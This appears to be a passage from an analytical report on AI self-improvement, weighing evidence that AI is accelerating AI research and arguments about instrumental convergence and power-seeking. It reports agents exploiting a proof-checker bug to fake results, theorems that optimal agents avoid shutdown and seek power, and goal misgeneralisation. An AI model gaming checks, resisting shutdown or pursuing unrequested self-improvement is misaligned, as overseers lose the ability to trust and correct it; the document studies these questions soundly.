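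It would help to know how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, and whether they are steadily getting better at it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size gives self-improvement a head start, but only a steadily improving ability could keep it going. AI researchers might develop such an ability, and Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases.

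In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham concluded that an acceleration might fade for lack of chips, data or experiments. They didn't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The supply of chips can also grow, and AI may help increase it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80% for building more chip factories. These odds are judgements, and the loops with better odds are also slower, because factories take years to build.

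More capable AI also raises income, and some of that income pays for more research, which creates another feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a simple simulation. In the simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. As with the 58-month limit, this is the date at which the equations break down. Still, the result shows that modest automation elsewhere can make a large difference if the economy keeps funding the research.

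### Seven bottlenecks and their counters

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow the move from AGI to superintelligence, with a possible counter to each.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | Possible counter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run short of good material for training | Synthetic data, simulations, self-play, and methods that learn from less |
| Money and natural resources | Spending, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency and large-scale construction |
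| Limits of neural networks | Adding to today's kind of model never produces AGI | Research into new methods, helped by existing AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort and larger experiments | AI researchers that choose better experiments and cost less to run |
| Abstraction barrier | Models trained on human ideas can't form fundamentally new ones | Large groups of fast copies, or learning directly from the world |
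| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above the human level quickly enough | AI that helps write tests and assists human graders |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead governments to limit progress | Economic pressure and competition between countries |

Many of the counters rely on AI, so they work only if the self-improvement loop is already fairly strong. For example, AI can hardly fix a shortage of good research ideas if that shortage keeps AI from improving. The last counter, competition between countries, is different because it might override a slowdown that the public had good reason to want.

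As an example of research getting harder, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. An AI company could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 within hours by moving chips from other work. Growth in effective compute would produce the same increase in little more than a year at no extra cost. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the growing difficulty of research to slow progress only slightly.

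That comparison is a little too favourable to AI. Research gets harder with each advance, not with each passing year, so faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. The same figures give a rough value of *r*. If the number of transistors doubled every two years for 45 years, it doubled about 22 times, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, so *r* is about 5. Chip research became far harder but still produced large gains. Progress didn't explode, because better chips did not do the research themselves.

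Evaluation seems the more serious obstacle. An AI that improves itself needs to know which changes are improvements, and the more it optimises for a test, the more likely it is to exploit the test's flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no way to stop it.

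Mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check, so the problem is likely to be worse in other fields. Genewein and colleagues suggest two remedies. AIs could generate new tests, for instance by setting each other problems. Or developers could judge systems by open-ended results such as scientific discoveries, which are harder to fake but happen too rarely to guide thousands of small changes. Neither remedy yet provides a fast measure of general ability. Without one, a self-improving system might make rapid progress on tasks a computer can score but little on others.

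### How much growth the argument has to assume

An *r* of 1.5 produces hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Thorstad's doubt is reasonable, because estimates of *r* describe past research done while computing grew unusually fast, and an explosion would need *r* to stay above 1 through many further doublings. Most growth in nature and industry that starts fast also levels off eventually, following an S-shaped curve.

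Efficiency may also be a poor guide to ability. If each fixed gain in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before, exponential growth in compute makes ability rise only at a steady rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index roughly follows this pattern, rising about 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed practical improvement, so 15 points could be the difference between a planner that needs constant correction and one that doesn't, or could make almost no difference in practice.

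Ord answers the general objection by arguing that a hyperbola needs to fit only part of the path. Nobody he knows of in the field expects infinite growth, and a curve that levels off at a million times today's efficiency would still have been explosive on the way. Chalmers argues that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Both replies show that an explosion could be large without being endless, but not that *r* would stay above 1 long enough for that to happen.

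Even a brief acceleration could matter, however, because it can leave the software's owner far ahead for years after it fades. Suppose *r* is 1.5 for the first five doublings and then falls to 0.7. The software becomes 32 times as efficient in 40 months, and each doubling then takes longer than the last. It still reaches a thousandfold gain about eight and a half years after the start, compared with about ten years at a steady pace of one doubling a year.

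Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI helps more with some parts of the work than others. For example, if the code that runs a calculation on a chip already achieves 50% of the possible speed, perfect code can only double the speed. Progress would then stall until AI also learned to improve something with more room for improvement.

Progress can be fast without a self-sustaining loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) project that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI's research effort matches that of humans, the total would suddenly start growing at roughly the AI rate. Much of that growth comes from larger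 training runs and more chips, so it could continue for a while even with *r* below 1.

The figure of 500 sounds more extreme than it is. Genewein and colleagues report that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the population of AIs to grow about 25-fold a year. The figure appears to come from comparing that increase of 2,400% with the 5% annual growth of human research. AI labour would double every 2.6 months and human research every 14 years, so by doubling time AI labour grows about 66 times faster, which is still a huge gap. But the projection also depends on continued growth in spending, the least secure part of the trend, and on research effort being what limits technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields such as drug development, where experiments take a long time.

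### Better at research, or better at planning

An acceleration in AI research might not produce better planners. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep speeding up its own development. An AI could become superb at speeding up training code and remain mediocre at judging suppliers. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, although a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that helped with everything.

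Timing also limits the benefit. With *r* at 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, software would become only about 7% more efficient during the six weeks that the port plan originally took. Progress would take more than four years to become fast enough to double efficiency within a single six-week job. Until then, self-improvement would mainly give the hospitals a better planner for the next crisis and would help much less with the current one.

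## How to judge whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. The *Technical primer*, a November 2026 guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that agents write and run code, fix research software and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If this help speeds up progress, the loop behind an intelligence explosion has at least started, although how far it goes depends on *r*. The four main kinds of evidence for a speedup, from weakest to strongest, are the amount of code AI writes, researchers' estimates of their own output, models' scores on fixed tasks, and the overall growth of AI capabilities.

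### Faster tasks and faster progress

A large speed-up on one task may have only a small effect on the next model. Suppose a research project takes ten days: four of coding, two of planning and discussion, and four of waiting for experiments. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project takes 6.5 days, so the research goes about 1.5 times as fast.

Capabilities speed up even less, because models also improve when companies use more and better chips. The table uses Genewein and colleagues' yearly growth factors, 3 for algorithms and 3.75 for hardware and investment together, and applies any speedup only to algorithms. Its last row converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 15 points per tenfold increase.

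| | Without AI help | With AI help | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 days | half a day | 8 |
| Whole project | 10 days | 6.5 days | 1.5 |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 3-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.5 |
| Yearly gain in effective compute | 11-fold | 20-fold | – |
| Yearly rise in the index | 16 points | 20 points | 1.25 |

The numbers of days in this example are invented, and a researcher who is waiting for one experiment can start another. But if AI has made coding eight times faster, its effect on research progress is probably much smaller.

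### Lines of code

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure measures how much code-writing people now delegate, but not who decided what to build or how long the checking took. An engineer saves no time if reviewing a program written entirely by AI takes her as long as writing it once did.

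The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. If the company would never have spent that long on the fixes, it gained less than four years of useful work.

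METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated what the eightfold increase might mean for research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, a researcher's output would then rise to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its previous level. Research also needs chips for experiments, so Kwa borrows an estimate that gives labour a weight of 0.55. Research as a whole would then be 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

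These figures give every line of code equal weight, however useful it is. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, researchers' output has only about doubled. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

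### Researchers' estimates of their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff who voted with emoji in informal polls estimated their own speedup at about 12 times on average.

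Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold productivity gain would require AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, whether they were in meetings, thinking or at the keyboard. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Kwa recalls an earlier METR study in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, so Anthropic's staff, who have plenty of experience, may be less prone to it.

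The wording of the question also matters. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because people use AI for tasks that it makes easy but that matter little. In the same survey, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so the trend depends on their memory of the year before.

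METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Surveys are more useful for learning which parts of the job have changed than for measuring how much faster a company is working.

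### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

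Because the task stays the same, the result is good evidence that newer models do this kind of work better. But the 52-fold figure measures how fast the finished program runs, not how fast Claude works compared with a person or how much faster Anthropic's research moves. Also, engineers have probably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains leading models, as AlphaEvolve's saving of only 1% suggests.

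Other tests try to measure judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, neither figure shows that a model has better judgement than a researcher, but the rise between the two models is more informative.

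A fixed test also can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down once models score near its maximum. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a similar warning about its most concrete tests in its August risk report.

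Open-ended research is harder to test, and AI does worse at it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a Tech Policy Press article, describes a study in which AI agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. The people who wrote those papers then graded the agents' research. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and starting again when an approach failed. By contrast, the nine Claude agents that beat two researchers in April had a computer to score every attempt.

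### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The growth of capabilities is the strongest evidence because it reflects the whole research process, including failed experiments, time spent on reviews and waits for chips. METR examined this growth at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

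The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of forum comments, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa writes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Most of the team settled on about twice the old rate for well-specified tasks, but would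 not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Applying the same 80% to the estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives about 1.3.

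Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions, which the company said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been removed, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

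Anthropic had already published a vaguer version of the same finding in August, when it announced that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

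### Other explanations for the rise

Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks consist largely of tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. Developers now train models on such tasks using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces whatever text led to a correct answer. Models may therefore improve quickly on the index without gaining the other abilities they would need to run their own development. This objection is a good reason not to read the figure of 1.9 as a measure of planning ability, but it is less damaging to METR's own claim, which covers only well-specified tasks.

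He also points to Anthropic's financial interest. METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so the timing doesn't discredit the estimate. But Anthropic decided what evidence the public could see when it had a great deal to gain from appearing to make fast progress.

A rival explanation comes from the history of the index. In a forum comment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar factor until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale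 training in reasoning a year later.

If so, METR's 80% is much too high. METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025, which leaves some room for this explanation, but it also thinks AI is the main reason scores are still rising so fast. The evidence that might settle the question is redacted.

Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. dprkay comments that a large jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits METR's data quite well. Scores from newer, unreleased models make it less likely that a jump alone explains the rise. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models raised the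 estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If AI doesn't make compute grow faster, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
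2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't grow faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, the speed-up may have to be about 10 times.

The result is close to the October poll's figure of 12 times. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. That would help more than hiring ten times as many people.

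The growth rates in the table near the start of this section lead to a similar figure. Algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast to double overall progress, and squaring 3.2 gives a speedup of about 10 times in researchers' work. But this result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If AI made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, the same steps imply a speedup of about 3 times, close to Kwa's 2.8. Public evidence can't distinguish a threefold gain from a tenfold one, and an emoji poll that happens to match the larger figure adds little evidence for it.

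Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's central figures are close enough to the threshold that whether Anthropic has crossed it may depend on whether to count acceleration that AI didn't cause.

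Doubling the pace of research once doesn't mean it will double again. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The assessment also counts against the strictest views about chip shortages, since extra work from AI has already sped up research without hitting a limit, though a shortage could still appear later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

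### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

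Huxiu reports that, as of September, AI had completed 91.3% of DeepMind's internal code changes. But the company counted only 11.9% of requests to merge code as fully autonomous, meaning people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% still needed people to set the direction, correct mistakes or rewrite parts by hand. This division is rough, since a change that took four short messages falls into the same group as one that an engineer largely rewrote.

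METR's finding and DeepMind's can both be true, because each compares a company with its own past. Anthropic may have sped up while Google did not. The two companies use different indexes, so outsiders can't tell which is now improving faster. But AI writes a similarly large share of the code at both companies, and only one appears to have sped up, so that share reveals little about whether AI is speeding up research.

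The pace can also stay steady while AI is helping, because AI may be supplying some of the extra effort that each new advance requires. To measure AI's contribution, a company would have to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, which is much harder than drawing a trend line.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident the following month. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. In that loose sense, his remark is compatible with a steady index, though it is harder to reconcile with October's explanation of Argon's high score, which credited chips and investment.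 DeepMind's models may have become more useful in the meantime, but an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend. More frequent releases aren't conclusive either, because a company can release models twice as often with half the improvement in each.

### A system that rewrites its own tools

A small experiment can test the self-improvement loop more directly than a study of a whole company. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. Some of the changes can also make it better at finding later ones. AIDE², from the company Weco, also rewrites its own tools. In eight days of running unattended, it produced seven successive improvements.

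Seven improvements in a row show that a system can improve itself without human help for more than a week, but they don't by themselves show that it became better at finding improvements. If each one raised performance by 10%, the final version would be almost twice as good as the original, even if that skill had never changed. The time between improvements isn't a reliable measure of the skill either, since later improvements are usually harder to find.

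A fair test would give the first and last versions the same new program to improve, with equal time and computing power. If the last version improved it more, that would suggest the system had become better at improving programs, at least programs of that kind. Testing the versions in between would show whether the gains were growing or shrinking from one version to the next.

Even after a clear success, people would still do much of the work of improving AI. Klainerman argues that improving parts of a system under human direction is very different from a process that sustains itself. He compares AI researchers to chemists, who can make many of the components of a living cell but can't assemble them into one that keeps itself going. The comparison helps explain why a system that rewrites its tools for eight days, on chips that people supply, is a long way from one that designs and trains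 its own successor, but it doesn't show that self-sustaining improvement is impossible.

### Questions to ask about the next claim

- **What became faster?** It could be a single task, a researcher's working day, the search for better algorithms or the growth of capabilities. Only the last is overall progress.
- **What is the comparison period?** A slow stretch beforehand makes a later rise look steeper. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had one before late 2025.
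- **What else changed?** New staff, more chips and new training methods can all speed up progress without any help from AI.
- **Does the margin of error include the choice of method?** METR's interval started at 1.5, but some reasonable analyses gave 1.1.
- **Could a computer mark the answers?** If so, the result may not extend to work that requires judgement, such as deciding which supplier to trust.
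- **Is there a number?** "Less than twice as fast" could mean 1.2 or 1.97.
- **Which models does it cover?** Companies use unreleased models internally, so public releases can give a late picture of progress.
- **Who chose what to publish?** An outside evaluator can reach an independent conclusion and still be unable to show why.
- **Is the speed-up itself growing?** A single doubling of the pace isn't an intelligence explosion.

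## Whether a system would seek to improve itself

In most of the examples so far, people decided to have an AI work on improving AI. The argument that an AGI would out-plan people often includes the stronger claim that a capable system would try to improve itself even if nobody asked it to, because greater ability would help with whatever else it was trying to do.

### Why ability helps with almost any goal

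In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own workings and improve themselves. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he called preventing such systems from improving themselves "really a hopeless task" and suggested instead making sure that they behave well as they do it.

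Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, which are goals an agent pursues for their own sake, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, a faster algorithm could help both an agent that calculates digits of pi and one that delivers medicine.

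Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge to, and a machine could likewise improve itself without ambition or enjoyment.

Yudkowsky and Soares state the conclusion more flatly in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page that accompanies their book. They write that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since almost anyone can pursue a goal better by becoming smarter. Bostrom gives more exceptions, and simple arithmetic shows why they matter.

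### When an upgrade is worth a month

Suppose an agent has a five-month project with a 40% chance of success. It could first spend a month upgrading itself, which would raise the chance to 70%. If the deadline is six months away, the agent should upgrade. If it is five months away, upgrading would make the project late and cut the chance of success to zero.

The effect of a delay is often less certain. If the agent still has a probability *q* of finishing on time after the upgrade, its chance of success is 0.7*q*, which is higher than 40% only if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

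The agent's goal also matters. Suppose each attempt takes one month instead of five, and the attempts succeed or fail independently. The table compares an agent that needs a single success with one whose goal is as many successes as possible.

| Months until deadline | Chance of at least one success, without upgrade | With upgrade | Average number of successes, without upgrade | With upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
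| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 70% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 78% | 91% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 95% | 99.8% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 4.8 | 7.7 |

For the agent that needs one success, the upgrade helps most when the deadline is about three months away. With a year to go, it would almost certainly succeed without the upgrade. It would still upgrade if raising that chance were its only goal, but not if it had a better use for the month. For the agent that wants as many successes as possible, the upgrade becomes more valuable the more time it has. Bostrom similarly expects an agent to have especially strong reason to improve itself when its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence.

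Whether an upgrade makes sense can therefore depend on the wording of the request. A machine that works overnight could finish the plan for the closed port in about eight working days. If the hospitals wanted the best plan it could produce within six weeks, it could spend four weeks on an upgrade and still be on time. But if they wanted a workable plan as soon as possible, the upgrade would only delay it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a similar example of an agent that has no reason to make itself smarter first, because its only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

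### What the argument assumes

An agent has a reason to improve itself only if its goal concerns the future. A system that aims only to answer the current question well gains nothing from being more capable next month. The agent must also realise that it could improve itself and that this would help it achieve its goal. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising such opportunities.

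Sotala points out that a digital mind can modify itself sensibly only if it understands its own design well enough to know which changes would help. It also needs the computing power and permission to train a new version, and an AI instance planning hospital deliveries, for example, usually has neither.

Finally, self-improvement has to be worth the time and resources it takes. According to Bostrom, an agent might prefer less intelligence if thinking takes too much time or storage, or if it can rely on good expert advice. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. A planner might need fewer resources to use an existing routing program than to improve itself.

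### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model consisting of states (the possible situations), actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

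A small example shows how the theorems work. A robot can turn left into one room or right into a corridor that leads to two rooms, and it has to stay in whichever room it chooses. Suppose the rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the robot cares only about its reward in the long run. Turning right is optimal in four of the six possible orders, because two of the three rooms are on the right.

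If shutdown replaces the room on the left and a thousand rooms replace the two on the right, there are 1,001 possible outcomes. When their rewards all differ, shutdown is the best outcome in only one in 1,001 of the possible ways to arrange those rewards. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on how the states connect, a choice that offers a copy of everything another choice offers, plus more, is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards.

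Power here means roughly the best reward an agent could achieve from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2, the average reward of staying there. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. By this definition, staying active usually gives an agent more power than being shut down.

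The theorems do not establish how likely a real system is to behave this way. "Most" means most possible reward functions, but developers don't pick one at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they warn that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal in complex ones.

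*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond optimal decision-making to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. A related thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that the prediction applies to trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward function used to train them.

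The 2021 theorems also have little bearing on self-improvement. An optimal policy already chooses the best action in every state, so better thinking can't improve it. An upgrade would matter only if it opened up new options, for example by giving the agent more computing power. The theorems directly support the claim that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but a further argument is needed to show that a system would redesign itself.

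### Having an ability and paying for it

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, the upgrade in the example isn't worth pursuing when the deadline is too close, even though it would be useful to have.

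Gallow tests how far goals converge by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that instrumental reasoning makes her favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires and give her more choices later. But he finds that the odds of her choosing to enhance her own intelligence are no better than even.

The odds are even because every set of desires that makes an upgraded future better has a mirror-image set that makes it worse. Some of these desires would be very strange, such as a wish to remain exactly as slow as one is now. Developers are much more likely to give a system goals about results in the world, such as getting medicine to hospitals, and an upgrade is not bad in itself under those goals. An upgrade can also give an agent more options later, which Gallow finds Sia would favour. His result undermines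 the claim that intelligence alone leads to self-improvement, but it is less of a problem for claims about systems with ordinary practical goals.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates claims about what would help an agent achieve a goal from claims about what the agent would do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that the argument for catastrophe requires the stronger claim that systems would pursue power so strongly that humanity would permanently lose control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which often seek power without trying to wipe out every rival.

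Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, although we need to know how systems will behave after people have tried to design them well. This is a fair criticism of the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't show that the designers will succeed. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue separately that choosing the right rewards is hard.

The strength of a system's reason matters less for self-improvement than for a takeover. Even a weak reason would be enough for a system to choose an upgrade that is safe, allowed and takes few resources. But an instruction not to upgrade could also easily override a weak reason, as long as the system gives enough weight to instructions.

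### The successor might not share its maker's goals

Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that self-improvement would be dangerous for the AI itself. Many people fear that a more capable AI would have goals that conflict with their own, and an AI that built a more capable successor would face the same problem. Salib uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

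His main example is a machine that learned to make paper clips by receiving a reward for each one it produced. Suppose it copies this reward rule into a more capable successor. If the rule gives each machine credit only for its own paper clips, the two will compete for steel.

Giving both machines the same reward rule wouldn't solve the problem either, because a system may learn a goal that differs from the one its training rewarded. The original machine might have learned to value bending metal because bending earned rewards. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips but would be a failure by the original machine's goal.

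Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have seen it in practice. In an experiment that Salib describes, an AI received rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key helped it earn more rewards. When researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

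An AI couldn't simply copy its learned goals into a successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters and very hard to interpret. An AI that retrained itself would also risk changing its goals. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib notes that if an AI's goals did change, the new version would want to keep the new ones.

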